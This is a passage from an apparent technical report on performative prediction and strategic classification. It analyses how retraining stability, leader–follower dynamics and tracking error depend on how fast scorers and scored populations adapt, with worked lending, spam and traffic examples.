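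In the example, the scorer predicts a number under squared error, so β and γ are equal, and the next outcome is 1 + a × (last outcome) + a × (prediction). The scorer always predicts the last outcome, so each outcome is 1 plus 2a times the one before. With a = 0.4 and a first outcome of 1, the outcomes start at 1, 1.8, 2.44 and approach 5. With a = 0.6, they start at 1, 2.2, 3.64 and grow without limit. If the outcome depended only on the prediction, as 1 + 0.6 × (prediction), retraining would settle at 2.5.

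Memory itself does not make retraining unstable. The stability threshold is the same as in the basic model once the sensitivity includes the delayed part of the response. In this example, if the scorer raises its prediction by 1 and keeps it there, the outcome rises by 0.6 at first, and the effect eventually builds up to 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. In general, Brown and colleagues' assumptions allow a long-run sensitivity of up to a/(1 − a). Substituting that for ε in the old condition, εβ/γ < 1, gives exactly their new condition. The same substitution turns the old limit on the distance between stable and optimal rules, 2Lε/γ, into theirs.

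The theorem is less useful for populations that are simply slow. Under geometric decay, the old data keep a weight of 1 − λ, so a must be at least 1 − λ. The condition also requires a to be below ½, because β is never less than γ. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to populations in which half or fewer catch up each round.

A direct calculation fills the gap. Suppose the data are a distance W from the stable pair's data. The refitted rule would bring a fully responsive population within ρW, where ρ is the contraction factor of the basic model. But only a share λ responds, so the new distance is at most

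(1 − λ)W + λρW = [1 − λ(1 − ρ)] × W

This is less than W whenever ρ is below 1, however small λ is, but a smaller λ means more rounds. With ρ = 0.5, cutting the distance to a thousandth of its starting value takes 10 rounds if everyone responds in each round, and 52 if a quarter do.

Brown and colleagues also analyse a delayed variant, in which the scorer refits its rule only once the data have almost stopped moving. They guarantee convergence when the long-run ρ is below ½. This stricter limit allows for adaptation still unfinished at each refit. Ordinary retraining needs a fixed number of extra rounds for every tenfold gain in precision, while the delayed variant needs more for each successive gain, because it also has to wait longer before each refit.

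These results assume that the scorer sees the whole population. If the scorer sees only a limited sample, the number of cases per round required for Brown and colleagues' guarantee grows exponentially with the number of facts recorded about each case. They add that a scorer has no clear way to check whether a fixed transition map exists, so they treat their guarantees as conditional on its existence.

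### Groups that learn about the rule at different times

People may also adapt at different times because news of a rule reaches some later than others. Brown and colleagues model this with k groups of equal size. The first group responds to the current rule, the second to the previous one, and so on. They prove that whenever ρ is below 1, the rule settles whether the scorer retrains as usual or waits k rounds each time for all the groups to catch up.

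They tested both schedules on the credit simulator from earlier sections, with three groups that began as copies of the same borrowers. Gaming strengths were ε = 1, 25 and 75. Ordinary retraining always converged in fewer rounds. At ε = 1 and 25, the delayed schedule needed fewer refits, which matters if refitting is expensive. Accuracy was high long before the rules stopped changing, except at ε = 75, where it rose much more slowly under the delayed schedule.

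The groups differed only in when they learned about the rule, so any gap in how the lender treated them came from that difference. At ε = 25, over the first ten rounds, the first group to learn received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the last group under ordinary retraining and 2.09% more under the delayed schedule. The gap then closed, but a temporary gap can still matter to someone who applies for a mortgage only once. Brown and colleagues had expected the delayed schedule to be fairer because it lets everyone catch up, but they saw no clear advantage.

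Staggered responses can let retraining settle even when gaming is strong. Suppose k groups each respond to a different one of the credit-line lender's last k weights, so that its best-fitting weight is 1 − b × (the average of those weights). Retraining every round then settles for any positive b below k. With three groups, the limit on b is 3, compared with 1 if everyone responds immediately. If the lender waits for all three groups to respond before each refit, the limit goes back to 1.

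Spreading the response out over time helps here, but delaying all of it would not. If all three groups learned about each rule two rounds late, the lender would still react to a full response, only an older one. The limit would be 1 again, and the swings would take longer.

### An illustration with adaptation steps and updates

The next example uses invented numbers to compare the speed of adaptation with the frequency of updates. As before, if applicants responded in full to a weight of θ, the best-fitting weight would be 1 − bθ. Now it moves only a share λ of the remaining way there in each step, and the lender refits every n steps. Between two refits it covers a share

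λₙ = 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

of the distance. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, use the same formula for the data as a whole.

At each refit the lender adopts the weight that fits best at that moment, so the next weight is

θ + λₙ(1 − bθ − θ)

The stable point is 1/(1 + b), the same as without memory. Each refit multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − λₙ(1 + b), so for positive b, retraining converges only if b is below 2/λₙ − 1. The table uses λ = 0.25.

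| Steps per update (n) | Share of adjustment completed (λₙ) | Retraining settles if b is below | Multiplier at b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 44% | 3.57 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 68% | 1.93 | −1.73 |
| 8 | 90% | 1.22 | −2.60 |
| unlimited | 100% | 1 | −3 |

Suppose b = 3, which is far too strong for the basic model to settle. The lender starts by ignoring the feature, then fits a weight of 1 to honest records. If it refits after every step, the next weight is 0.25, exactly the stable point, and it stays there. If it refits after every eight steps, applicants complete 90% of a very large response before each refit, and each swing in the weight is 2.6 times the size of the last. The formula soon gives negative weights. If the best-fitting weight can't fall below zero, the lender ends up alternating between about 0.07 and 0.71.

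Slow adaptation damps the oscillation because the lender sees the early part of the response and corrects its rule before the rest arrives. This damping disappears when applicants adapt for many steps between updates. If a step is a month, a lender that refits monthly settles on a stable rule, but refitting every eight months with the same applicants makes the rule keep swinging.

The multiplier is the same as for gradient steps in an earlier section, with λₙ in place of the step size η, so either side can damp the updates. A lender that can refit only every eight steps could move its weight just a quarter of the way to each new best fit. At b = 3, its weights would then be 1, 0.33, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25.

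A settled process can also become unstable even if the scorer changes nothing. Suppose the lender refits every two steps at b = 3, where the multiplier is −0.75. If advice about the score starts to spread faster and λ doubles to 0.5, the multiplier becomes −2, and small disturbances grow into wide swings. A long record of stable retraining is therefore evidence of stability only at the speed people adapted during that period.

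Slow adaptation makes the approach to the stable rule smoother, but it doesn't make that rule more useful. The resting weight, 1/(1 + b), doesn't depend on λ or n, so applicants end up gaming the feature as much as they would if they adapted quickly. At b = 3, the lender finally gives the feature a quarter of the weight that was right for honest records, and at b = 6, a seventh.

### What a scorer learns when it measures too early

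Early refits help retraining settle, but they distort estimates of how strongly people respond. Hardt's method estimates the feedback from the ratio of two successive changes in the rule. For the lender that refits after every step at b = 3, the weights 1, 0.25 and 0.25 give changes of −0.75 and 0. The ratio is 0, so the lender would conclude that its rule has no effect on the data, when gaming has cut the feature's weight by three quarters. In general the ratio is 1 − λₙ(1 + b), so the lender needs to know λₙ to work out b.

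A scorer looking for the performative optimum has a similar problem, since it needs to know how well each rule does after people have responded. Ray and colleagues therefore have the scorer hold each rule fixed for a number of steps before measuring its loss and adjusting the rule. With λ = 0.25, about 10% of the old data's influence remains after eight steps and 1% after sixteen. Because this influence fades so quickly, they proved that the method needs as many updates, up to logarithmic factors, as it would if people responded immediately. Their proof assumes that the loss after people respond is strongly convex.

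The main example is street parking. Many cities announce new prices each quarter, and drivers take time to notice them and change their routines. In simulations based on data from San Francisco's SFpark pilot, prices chosen this way brought occupancy closer to the city's target while lowering parking rates overall. A model generated the drivers' reactions, so the simulations don't show how fast real drivers adapt.

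A scorer may therefore want to update often to keep retraining stable, but wait longer between updates when it is testing a rule's effects. The lender could meet both goals by making small, well-separated changes to its weight, but it would take much longer to reach a good rule.

### One applicant at a time

Li and Wai (2021), in *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, study what happens when applicants adapt slowly and the scorer updates the rule after every case (greedy deployment). In their loan example, a few applicants notice the current rule at each step and move part of the way towards their best response. The scorer then sees the current record of one randomly chosen applicant. That record reflects older rules as well as the current one, so the slope the scorer computes from it is biased.

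Li and Wai proved that the scorer still reaches the stable point when ρ is below 1, if its steps are small enough and shrink at a suitable rate. The expected squared distance to that point still falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of steps, though slower adaptation makes it larger by a constant factor. Because the scorer's steps keep shrinking, its rule eventually changes so little that even slow applicants can keep up.

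In Li and Wai's credit simulation, an applicant who noticed the rule moved half the remaining distance to the best response. Retraining converged, and it took slightly longer when applicants moved more slowly. When the scorer made several updates for each step of adaptation, it got closer to the stable point in the same number of adaptation steps. But they set ε to 0.01, a value at which applicants hardly change their records, so the experiment doesn't test whether slow adaptation can prevent the swings caused by heavy gaming.

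### Less regular kinds of memory

Real populations are unlikely to close a constant share of the gap in every period. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) allows nonlinear dynamics, as when a political party tries to win over a population whose opinions are polarised and still evolving. Hardt lets both the stable signal and the feedback coefficient κ vary from round to round. If the size of κ always stays below 1 + δ by some margin, where δ is the penalty on large predictions, the starting rule's influence gradually fades with retraining. But the rule settles only if the signal and κ do. If they follow a yearly cycle, for instance, the rule eventually cycles too.

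Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee for no-regret algorithms to data that can depend in any way on every rule the scorer has used. But the guarantee compares the scorer only with fixed rules on the data that actually appeared, so a scorer can meet it even if its rules have led the population into a bad state.

### Slow self-fulfilling feedback

When self-fulfilling feedback (a negative b in the lender example) is strong, slow adaptation only slows the divergence, as small gradient steps do. At b = −1.5, if applicants respond in full before each refit, the weights go 1, 2.5, 4.75. If they complete only a quarter of the remaining response before each refit, the weights go 1, 1.38, 1.80. Both sequences grow without limit. Slower growth gives the lender more time to notice the drift, but retraining won't stop it.

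When the self-fulfilling feedback is weaker, slow adaptation only delays convergence. At b = −0.5, retraining settles at 2 however fast applicants adapt. Each refit leaves 87.5% of the distance to 2 when applicants complete a quarter of the response, compared with 50% when they complete all of it.

Feedback of this kind can build up gradually through changes in who stays in the population, even if nobody changes their behaviour. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), the size of each group of users changes over time depending on how accurate the predictions are for that group. Suppose people leave a service that predicts badly for them. The next refit then uses fewer cases from their group and may predict even worse for those who remain, so more of them leave. If this happens slowly enough, each refit will look like a minor adjustment to a slightly different set of users.

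## Does the side that updates faster come out ahead?

So far, the scored parties have reacted to the current rule, and only the scorer has looked ahead. But people can also learn how a scorer reacts to them. If a platform retrains every night, its users may care less about today's rule than about the one their behaviour will produce tomorrow. Speed then affects which side moves first, and moving second can be an advantage or a disadvantage.

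### How the slower side becomes the leader

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, let both sides learn over time. They divide time into epochs, in each of which the slower side updates once and then the faster side makes a fixed number of updates. The scored parties adapt at their own pace, and the scorer chooses whether to update more slowly ("proactive") or faster ("reactive") than they do.

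Their running example is a spam filter. Suppose the email provider keeps each filter for many months, while spammers rewrite their messages every week. The spammers have time to find out what gets past the filter and profit from it, so their best choice is the best response to the current filter. This is the usual order of play in strategic classification, with the scorer as leader.

Now suppose the provider retrains every couple of hours, and spammers still rewrite once a week. A message designed to beat Monday morning's filter faces that filter only until the next update, and for the rest of the week it faces filters that the provider has trained on that message. The spammers' income depends almost entirely on these later filters. This makes the spammers the leaders, even though they update more slowly, and they should send whatever messages lead the provider to train the filters most favourable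 to them.

Zrnic and colleagues cite earlier research on a similar case in ride-hailing, where drivers log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then log back on.

Their theorem shows that the slower side's average loss approaches the lowest it could achieve as leader, provided the faster side has time to finish its reply in each epoch and the slower side learns from the results of its own moves. A slow scorer therefore approaches the performative optimum, while a fast one ends up with the best fit to the behaviour the scored parties would choose as leaders.

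The slower side has the harder task because it has to learn how the other will respond. In Zrnic and colleagues' method, a slow scorer deploys slightly varied rules, as in the trials described earlier, and measures each one's loss after people have adapted. If that loss is convex, the average excess loss over the optimum falls in proportion to 1/T^(1/4) after T deployments, so halving it takes about 16 times as many deployments. A fast scorer only needs to fit current data, for instance by ordinary gradient descent. The scored parties must then learn how the scorer responds, and for that case the theorem establishes where the process ends up but not how long it takes.

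### When both sides prefer the scored parties to lead

Zrnic and colleagues give a regression example in which both the scorer and the scored parties do better if the scored parties lead, even though leading would let the scorer plan for their reply.

In its simplest form, each person has one feature with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the true outcome equals the feature. The scorer predicts the outcome as θ times the observed feature. Everybody can raise their feature by the same amount g, up to a budget of 3, and wants as high a prediction as possible. The scorer's loss, half the average squared error, is

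½ [(1 − θ)² + θ²g²]

The first term is the error from giving the feature too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming.

If the scorer leads, everyone uses the full budget of 3 for any positive weight. The loss is then lowest at θ = 0.1, where it is 0.45. Gaming raises each person's prediction by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

If the scored parties lead, they know that the scorer will respond with the best fit to their behaviour, θ = 1/(1 + g²), so more gaming makes the scorer rely less on the feature.

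| Shift g | Scorer's reply θ | Gain in prediction θg | Scorer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The scored parties do best with a shift of 1. They gain 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the scorer's loss falls from 0.45 to 0.25. By holding back, they keep the feature useful enough for the scorer to keep using it. If the budget were 1 or less, they would use all of it in either order, so the order would make no difference.

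Two features of this example limit how far it applies to real scoring. First, the prediction has no constant term. If the scorer could add one, it would subtract the common shift and make no errors, whichever side led. Second, the example treats the scored parties as a single player. When everyone else shifts by 1 and the weight is 0.5, one person who shifts by 3 gains 1.5 instead of 0.5 and has too little influence to change the next rule. If everyone reasons this way, the shift goes back to 3 and the weight to 0.1. The scored parties can benefit from leading only if they can restrain one another, or if one of them is large enough to influence the rule alone. The drivers who logged off together had managed to coordinate, but loan applicants who don't know each other probably can't.

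Zrnic and colleagues also proved that in logistic regression, neither side does worse when the scored parties lead, and in some cases both do strictly better. This result doesn't depend on the missing constant. It assumes that only people with a negative true outcome can game, again within a fixed budget, so subtracting the same amount from everyone would not undo the damage. The scored parties could lead with the shift they would have made in reply to the scorer's best published rule. The scorer would respond with that same rule, leaving them no worse off, and another shift might suit them better. The scorer does no worse either, because as leader it always faces the most harmful shift the budget allows, while as follower it may face a milder one.

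Their simulations used 100 cases with a single feature and ran for 50,000 epochs of 200 fast steps each. With a budget of 2 and 10% or 50% of the cases positive, both sides did better when the scored parties led. When 90% were positive, or when the budget was 1, it made no difference in the long run which side led. Another set of simulations, with two features, replaced the budget with a penalty that rose with the square of the shift. Both sides again did better when the scored parties led, although the gap shrank as the penalty for a given shift increased.

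These runs confirm the theory under its own assumptions but give little indication of how soon a real scorer would benefit. At one epoch per week, 50,000 epochs would take more than 950 years.

### When interests are opposed

If one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, following is never worse than leading. With L for the scorer's loss, this is the inequality

max over g of (min over θ of L) ≤ min over θ of (max over g of L)

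On the left side of the inequality, the scored parties choose g first and the scorer replies with the θ that suits it best. On the right side, the scorer commits first. Suppose a filter can check either links or attachments but not both, and spammers can hide their message in either. If the filter commits to checking links, the spammers use attachments and always get through. If the spammers commit first, the filter always catches them. Zrnic and colleagues note that the two sides of the inequality are equal only if there is a Nash equilibrium. The filter example has none unless the filter and the spammers can choose at random.

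Evolutionary biology has a parallel result. In *A slowly evolving host moves first in symbiotic interactions*, Damore and Gore modeled a host species and the much faster-evolving organisms that live on or in it. The populations end up as they would in a game where the host moves first. Moving first helps the host when the relationship benefits both species and harms it when the relationship is antagonistic.

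Strategic classification usually falls between these extremes. Applicants want high scores rather than inaccurate ones, and in the regression example they gain from keeping the scorer's errors small. A spammer and an email provider have fewer shared interests, so the provider has more reason to want to move last.

### A slow scorer has to anticipate the reply

Updating slowly doesn't by itself give a scorer the leader's result, because plain retraining usually leads to a stable point instead of the performative optimum. When choosing its rule, the scorer also has to account for how those it scores will respond.

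This difference doesn't show up in the fixed-budget example because everyone shifts by 3 under any positive weight, so plain retraining also arrives at θ = 0.1. It does appear if we replace the budget with a penalty, so that a shift of g reduces a person's payoff by g²/2, which corresponds to ε = 1 in the formula from the first section. The best response to a weight of θ is then a shift of θ, so a lower weight means less gaming.

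| Who looks ahead | Weight θ | Shift g | Scorer's loss | Scored parties' gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.145 | 0.174 |
| Neither side | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.159 | 0.233 |
| The scored parties | 0.805 | 0.492 | 0.097 | 0.275 |

A scorer that starts at a weight of 1 and retrains after each full response moves to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and so on, approaching the stable point of 0.682. A scorer that anticipated the response would choose 0.590, which reduces gaming enough to make the loss about 9% lower than at the stable point.

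The scored parties need foresight just as much. If the scorer retrains many times a day and the scored parties only respond to the rule they see, both sides again end up at 0.682. In this example, which side is faster matters only if the slower side looks ahead. When the scored parties look ahead, they game less, and both sides do better than in either of the other cases. As before, this requires the scored parties to act together.

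### Faster lenders can end up accepting more fakers

Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, reached a less favourable conclusion about fast scorers. They model a population of lenders, a population of good applicants who would repay a loan, and a population of bad applicants who would not unless they improved first. Each lender sets either a moderate or a strict threshold. Good applicants either apply as they are or put in extra effort to strengthen their application. Bad applicants either fake a better record, which is easy, or really improve, which is hard.

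In the basic version, moderate lenders can't detect faking. They accept all good applicants and everyone who fakes or improves. Strict lenders accept only good applicants who have strengthened their applications.

Lenders and applicants in this model change their behaviour by replicator dynamics, a standard model from evolutionary game theory. A strategy spreads if it currently earns more than its population's average, and it spreads faster when its advantage is bigger. Neither side calculates a best response or looks ahead. The parameter r is the lenders' speed of adaptation relative to the applicants', so at r = 5 lenders adapt five times as fast.

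In the case most relevant here, 85% of applicants are good. A lender gains 20 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant, faking costs 1, and improving or strengthening an application costs 5. Faking always takes over among bad applicants, because it costs less and lenders treat it the same as improvement. The process can then end in either of two states, with these average payoffs per applicant:

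| End state | Lender | Good applicant | Bad applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict lenders; good applicants pay to strengthen their applications | 17 | 45 | −1 |
| Moderate lenders; good applicants apply as they are | 9.5 | 50 | 49 |

Lenders prefer the strict state, and applicants prefer the moderate one, in which faking goes unchecked. Couto and colleagues ran the model from a grid of starting points covering every mixture of strategies. The share of starting points that led to unchecked faking rose from 30% at r = 1 to 52% at r = 5, so faster lenders ended up more often in the state that was worse for them.

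Speed can change which end state the process reaches from a given start, but it doesn't change what the end states are. The parameter r multiplies the rate at which lenders switch, and that rate is zero at an end state, so it stays zero for any r.

The payoffs suggest why. Once all bad applicants fake, a moderate threshold earns a lender more than a strict one as long as at least 45% of good applicants apply without strengthening their applications, because a strict lender turns all of those away. Good applicants start paying to strengthen their applications once more than 10% of lenders are strict. From many mixed starting points, lenders relax their thresholds while good applicants learn to meet the strict ones. If lenders adapt faster, strict thresholds may nearly disappear before good applicants have adjusted, and the market settles on moderate thresholds. If applicants adapt faster,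 strict lenders soon receive enough strengthened applications to earn more than moderate lenders.

Higher profits on good loans have a similar effect. At r = 1, doubling the gain from 10 to 20 raised the share of starting mixtures that lead to unchecked faking from 15% to 30%. These percentages weight every starting mixture equally, however implausible, so they don't estimate how often real markets would end up with unchecked faking.

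Better detection of faking changes the result much more than speed does. In a version of the model with equal numbers of good and bad applicants and a gain of 10 per good loan, every starting point tested led to the strict state when moderate lenders couldn't detect faking. When they could, 96% led to a state where lenders were moderate, good applicants applied as they were, and bad applicants improved.

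### Why the two models disagree

Couto and colleagues say that their finding does not entirely agree with that of Zrnic and colleagues, who found that both sides had lower losses when the scorer updated faster. They suggest that the difference may come from having a population of scorers instead of one. Four years earlier, Zrnic and colleagues had warned that they had examined only linear and logistic regression with simple goals for the scored parties, and that the general conditions under which leading or following is better remained unknown.

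Competition among scorers probably explains part of the difference. Lenders would all earn more if they were all strict, because good applicants would then strengthen their applications. But if one lender becomes strict while the others stay moderate, it loses its good applicants. A scorer with no competitors could be strict without losing them, because applicants would adapt to whatever threshold it chose.

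The lack of foresight matters at least as much. In the model of Zrnic and colleagues, the slower side leads because it learns how the other side responds to each of its moves. In replicator dynamics, both sides compare only current payoffs, so moving slowly doesn't let either side plan for the other's reaction. The gap in speed is also larger in their model, where the faster side practically finishes its response before the slower side moves again, whereas a lender at r = 5 is still adjusting while applicants change.

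Evolution can produce a leader without foresight, as the slow host in Damore and Gore's model shows. The populations in that model are structured, and symbionts can adapt to their particular host, so a host whose strategy prompts a good response can itself benefit from it. In the model of Couto and colleagues, every lender meets the same mixed pool of applicants, so a lender that prompts honest behaviour shares the benefit with all the others.

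Work on other species also gives no general rule about speed. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* simulates two species that benefit each other, one of which evolves eight times as fast as the other. The faster species gets the larger share of the benefits in the basic game, but the slower one does once the rewards for cooperation are large enough. As in the lending model, the rates matter because they change how many starting points lead to each outcome. *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey* reports earlier theory that fast evolution always helps in antagonistic relationships, then gives numerical examples in which either species can be ahead.

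Chance can also move a market from one state to another when there are only a few lenders. In *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos replaced the infinite populations with finite ones, in which individuals copy more successful peers and occasionally switch at random. They kept the total at 300 and made 80% of the applicants good. When moderate lenders couldn't detect faking, the strict state was much more common with 10 lenders than with 100, and most common with about 30. They didn't vary the relative speed of the two sides, so it's unclear whether fast updating would still favour unchecked faking in a market with few lenders.

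### Forecasts that flip back and forth

Speed also determines whether people have responded to a forecast by the time it is scored. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) studied this for yes-or-no outcomes in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*. Under what they call slow deployment, people have responded to a forecast by the time its error is measured, while under rapid deployment they have responded only to the previous forecast.

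They mostly consider a scorer that knows how people respond and minimises its total error over time, giving later errors less weight. When people respond strongly and in the opposite direction to the forecast, this scorer can behave very differently under the two schedules.

Suppose two roads, A and B, are equally likely to be less busy when the forecast favours neither. A forecast of "certainly A" draws so many drivers to A that A's chance of being the less busy road falls to 10%, and likewise for B. These numbers are invented, but they fit the straight-line response that Tsoy and colleagues assume.

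Under slow deployment, a forecast of "certainly A" would be wrong 90% of the time. The best forecast is 50–50, with an average squared error of 0.25. Under rapid deployment, the scorer can do better by alternating between A and B. If it forecast B yesterday, drivers avoid A today, so A has a 90% chance of being the less busy road. A forecast of "certainly A" then has an average squared error of only 0.1, and tomorrow the scorer forecasts B. Starting this pattern raises the error at first, but the later reduction outweighs that increase if the scorer gives enough weight to later days.

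The forecasts are accurate because the scorer causes the swings it predicts. The fast scorer comes out well ahead by its own measure, but traffic shifts from one road to the other every day. Tsoy and colleagues note that such oscillation may be undesirable.

The scorer's foresight causes this oscillation. In their model, a scorer that repeats the last average it observed settles down under rapid deployment, even when the response is strong. The retraining in earlier sections oscillated because the scorer failed to anticipate the response, whereas here the scorer anticipates it and benefits from the oscillation.

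The results are milder when people respond less strongly. If the scorer cares about only one period, it has no reason to distort its forecast under rapid deployment, because it measures its error before people respond. If it cares about several periods, it still distorts its forecasts somewhat, because that makes later outcomes easier to predict.

### When both sides update at the same speed

If neither side is clearly faster, neither has time to finish responding to the other, and the two can keep reacting to each other in a cycle. Couto and colleagues found such a cycle in another version of their lending model, where lenders and applicants adapt at the same speed and half of the applicants are good. In this version, strict lenders tell rejected applicants what they need to change, and bad applicants who then really improve get loans.

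With Couto and colleagues' numbers, and if good applicants apply as they are, bad applicants do better by faking than by improving when fewer than 8% of lenders are strict. Lenders do better with moderate thresholds than with strict ones when fewer than 20% of bad applicants fake. If strict lenders become rare, faking spreads. Once more than 20% of bad applicants fake, more lenders become strict, until bad applicants again do better by improving. Faking then declines, lenders return to moderate thresholds, and the cycle repeats. Couto and colleagues consider this cycle better for most of those involved than the other outcomes, because good applicants avoid extra costs and many bad applicants improve.

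Behaviour in that model changes continuously, but real updates come in steps, which can turn a steady cycle into one that grows. A game with two numbers shows this. Let θ be how far the scorer's weight is above its resting value, and g how far gaming is above its resting level. The scorer loses θ × g, and the scored parties gain the same amount. When θ is positive, the scored parties gain by gaming more, and when g is positive, the scorer benefits from lowering the weight. Neither side has a reason to move if both numbers are zero.

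Each side takes a gradient step of size η, based on what the other did in the last round:

new θ = θ − ηg

new g = g + ηθ

The squared distance from the resting point is θ² + g². After one round it is

(θ − ηg)² + (g + ηθ)² = (1 + η²)(θ² + g²)

The distance from the resting point therefore grows in every round. The combined step is always at right angles to the line from the resting point, so it ends slightly outside the circle around that point on which it started. With η = 0.1 the distance doubles about every 139 rounds, and smaller steps slow the growth but don't stop it.

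The order of updates within a round also matters. In the table, η = 1 and each pair gives θ and then g.

| Round | Both sides update at once | The scorer updates, then the scored parties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (−4, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| 5 | (−4, −4) | (0, −1) |
| 6 | (0, −8) | (1, 0) |

When both sides update at once, the path spirals outward. When they alternate, so that the scored parties see the scorer's new weight before they move, the path returns to its start after six rounds. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), a paper on pairs of neural networks that train against each other, proves both results for this two-number game. With alternating updates, the numbers stay bounded but never settle, although their averages over time approach the resting point.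 *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) covers games of this kind with many variables, where simultaneous steps also diverge and alternating steps stay bounded if they are small enough.

The example is a worst case because nothing in it pulls either side back towards the resting point. Real losses usually have some curvature. If the scorer adds a penalty of θ²/2 to its loss, the same simultaneous steps settle for any η below 1. Two sides that update at equal speeds can therefore still settle, but the scorer is more dependent on curvature or penalties for that to happen.

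A large difference in speed can also end it. Anagnostides and colleagues cite Zrnic and colleagues as showing that separating the two timescales can stabilise learning. Suppose g in the two-number game must stay between −1 and 1, and the scored parties respond fully before each of the scorer's steps. When the weight is above its resting value, they game as much as they can, and the scorer lowers the weight. When it is below, they game as little as they can, and the scorer raises it. Every step therefore points towards the resting weight, and steps that shrink at a suitable rate will reach it.

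To use speed in this way, a scorer has to know how fast the scored parties adapt. Zrnic and colleagues assume that it does, and suggest that large platforms could estimate that speed from the systems they use to detect changes in their data. They also assume that the scored parties can't change their own pace. If both sides could choose their pace, and both wanted to lead, each would try to be the slower one. Zrnic and colleagues point out that this might stop the two sides from interacting at all.

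## Can updates keep up when new exploits keep appearing?

So far, this report has assumed that a given rule always leads to the same data in the end, however long people take to respond. But people also invent exploits, which are new ways of gaming a rule. Applicants who used to open extra credit lines might discover that joining a relative's old credit card account works better, and a rule that had settled would then stop fitting the data. If exploits keep appearing, the stable point keeps moving. A scorer that retrains regularly can stay within some distance of that point. How large the distance is depends on how fast the point moves, how strongly people respond and how long each update takes.

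### A stable point that moves

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, mix two kinds of data. In each round, a share q comes from an outside source that changes over time for its own reasons, and the rest responds to the deployed rule θ:

data in round t = (1 − q) × D(θ) + q × Pₜ

Pₜ stands for the outside data in round t, which might reflect the season, a new law or the state of the market. Each round has its own stable point, where retraining would settle if the outside data stopped changing.

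As noted earlier, the contraction factor shrinks in proportion to the share of the data that responds:

ρ = (1 − q) × εβ/γ

Each refit therefore brings the rule closer to that round's stable point if ε is below γ/((1 − q)β). If the share q varies from round to round, its smallest value sets the limit on ε.

There is no longer a fixed rule to converge to, so Lee and Zrnic measure regret against the moving target. They take the loss of the deployed rule minus the loss of that round's stable rule, and add up these differences over all rounds. For full retraining, they proved that the total is at most

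L/(1 − ρ) × (initial distance from the stable point + total distance the stable point travels)

Here L is the most that a rule's loss, measured after people respond, can change per unit change in the rule. If the outside data eventually stop changing, the total stays finite and the average excess loss per round goes to zero. If the stable point moves by the same amount each round, the bound grows in proportion to the number of rounds, and the average excess loss may not shrink. Lee and Zrnic don't know how close their bound is to the best possible one.

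They tested retraining on records of 30,000 credit card customers, with simulated gaming in one part of the data and people who never game in the other. Data from the second group helped the scorer when that group stayed the same throughout, and regret was lowest when it made up all of the data, but when the simulation changed the group at random in each round, regret was lower if its share shrank quickly. The simulated gaming followed the best-response formula exactly, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not show how fast real populations drift.

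### How far behind the scorer stays

The proof of the regret bound rests on an inequality for a single round, which also gives a simple formula for the lag. Let e be the distance between the deployed rule and the current stable point. Retraining reduces it to at most ρe. By the time the new rule is in use, the stable point has moved by up to Δ, so the next distance is at most

ρe + Δ

If e equals Δ/(1 − ρ), this expression gives Δ/(1 − ρ) again. Larger distances shrink towards that value, so in the long run the error is at most

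Δ/(1 − ρ)

The error can be as large as twice the movement per round (Δ) if ρ is 0.5, and ten times if ρ is 0.9. Even when nobody responds to the rule (ρ = 0), the error can be as large as Δ, because the scorer always fits its rule to the previous round's data.

Now suppose the stable point drifts by v per day and the scorer updates every T days. Then Δ is vT, and the bound becomes

vT/(1 − ρ)

In a made-up example, a weight's stable value drifts by 0.001 per day, the lender refits every 30 days, and ρ is 0.5. The error then settles at no more than 0.06. If the drift doubles, the bound rises to 0.12, but refitting every 15 days would keep it at 0.06.

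The actual lag can be smaller than the bound, because it depends on the direction of the feedback. Suppose new exploits make the feature steadily less informative for the credit-line lender with b = 0.5, so that its stable weight falls by 0.03 per round. The lender's weight is always too high, but gaming makes each refit overshoot downwards, the same direction the stable weight is moving. The weight settles 0.02 above its stable value, while the bound is 0.06. Under gaming, the lag with a steady drift of Δ per round is Δ/(1 + b). Self-fulfilling feedback of the same strength doesn't cause this overshoot, so the lag reaches the full bound.

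Feedback also affects how far the stable point moves in the first place. Lee and Zrnic showed that if the outside data shift by a distance d and their share stays at q, the stable point moves by at most qd/(1 − ρ), multiplied by β/γ. Combining this with the lag formula puts 1 − ρ in the denominator twice:

largest lag = (β/γ) × qd/(1 − ρ)²

In this table β and γ are equal, and ρ would be 0.8 if all the data responded to the rule.

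| Share of outside data (q) | ρ | Largest lag, as a multiple of d |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

The bound is largest when a quarter of the data come from outside, because outside data add drift to follow but reduce the feedback that amplifies it. A little drift can therefore cause a considerable lag if most of the population reacts strongly to the rule.

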